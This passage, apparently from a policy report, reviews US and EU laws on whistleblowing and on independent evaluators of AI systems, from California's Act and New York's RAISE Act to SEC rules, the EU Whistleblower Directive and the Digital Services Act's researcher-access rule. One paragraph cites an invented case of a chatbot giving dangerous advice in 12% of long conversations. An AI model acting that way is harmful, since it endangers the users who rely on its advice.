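| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone reporting a suspected crime or other breach of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence | Blocks trade-secret claims |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learned of a breach of EU law through their work | The company or authorities, and the public in limited cases | Overrides it |

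California's Act forbids contracts that stop the employees it protects from reporting a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so a chatbot that gives bad advice to thousands of people separately would probably not qualify. The Act does not protect outside evaluators, although they may know just as much.

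From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but it gives evaluators no right to publish. Whistleblowers in New York will have to rely mainly on the state's general labour law. That law protects employees and some individual contractors from retaliation if they tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

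Securities rules may be useful to evaluators. They forbid a company to enforce, or even threaten to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against anyone who contacts the SEC, including people outside the company. In 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI, alleging that its agreements discouraged such contact. If an AI company assured investors that its models were safe and an evaluator had evidence that the company knew otherwise, the evaluator could take that evidence to the SEC, but the rules would not allow the evaluator to post it online.

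European law goes further. Since August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. A person who properly reports such a breach does not violate a confidentiality agreement, and no contract can waive that protection. The Directive covers self-employed people and contractors' staff as well as employees, so it probably covers many evaluators, though a court might have to decide whether it covers unpaid ones. It also protects going public, but usually only after the authorities have failed to act in time, or if the public faces imminent or obvious danger.

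None of these laws would have helped the university team in the invented case if it had signed a bad contract. Giving dangerous advice in 12% of long conversations may not break any law, so the team may have had no violation to report. A court could refuse to enforce the contract on public interest grounds, but the team would find that out only after publishing and being sued. A federal bill introduced in 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect AI companies' employees and contractors who report a substantial danger, even if it breaks no existing law. Like these laws, the bill covers reporting, so it would not make a confidential study publishable.

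Most outside assessment in the United States still depends on company promises. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four assessors because they were voluntary, but thought they fell short of what Altman had promised two months earlier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of state, federal and industry plans. The publication rights in those plans will matter as much as the requirement for an assessment, because a company could satisfy the requirement alone with a report that nobody outside the company reads.

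The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms and search engines, offers lawmakers a model for a stronger rule. Researchers who want a platform's private data to study serious risks to the public apply to a national regulator, not to the company. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The platform can object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. The company therefore has no approval right to waive, and it cannot withdraw access from a researcher who offends it. The rule applies to an AI chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the service as a very large platform or search engine.
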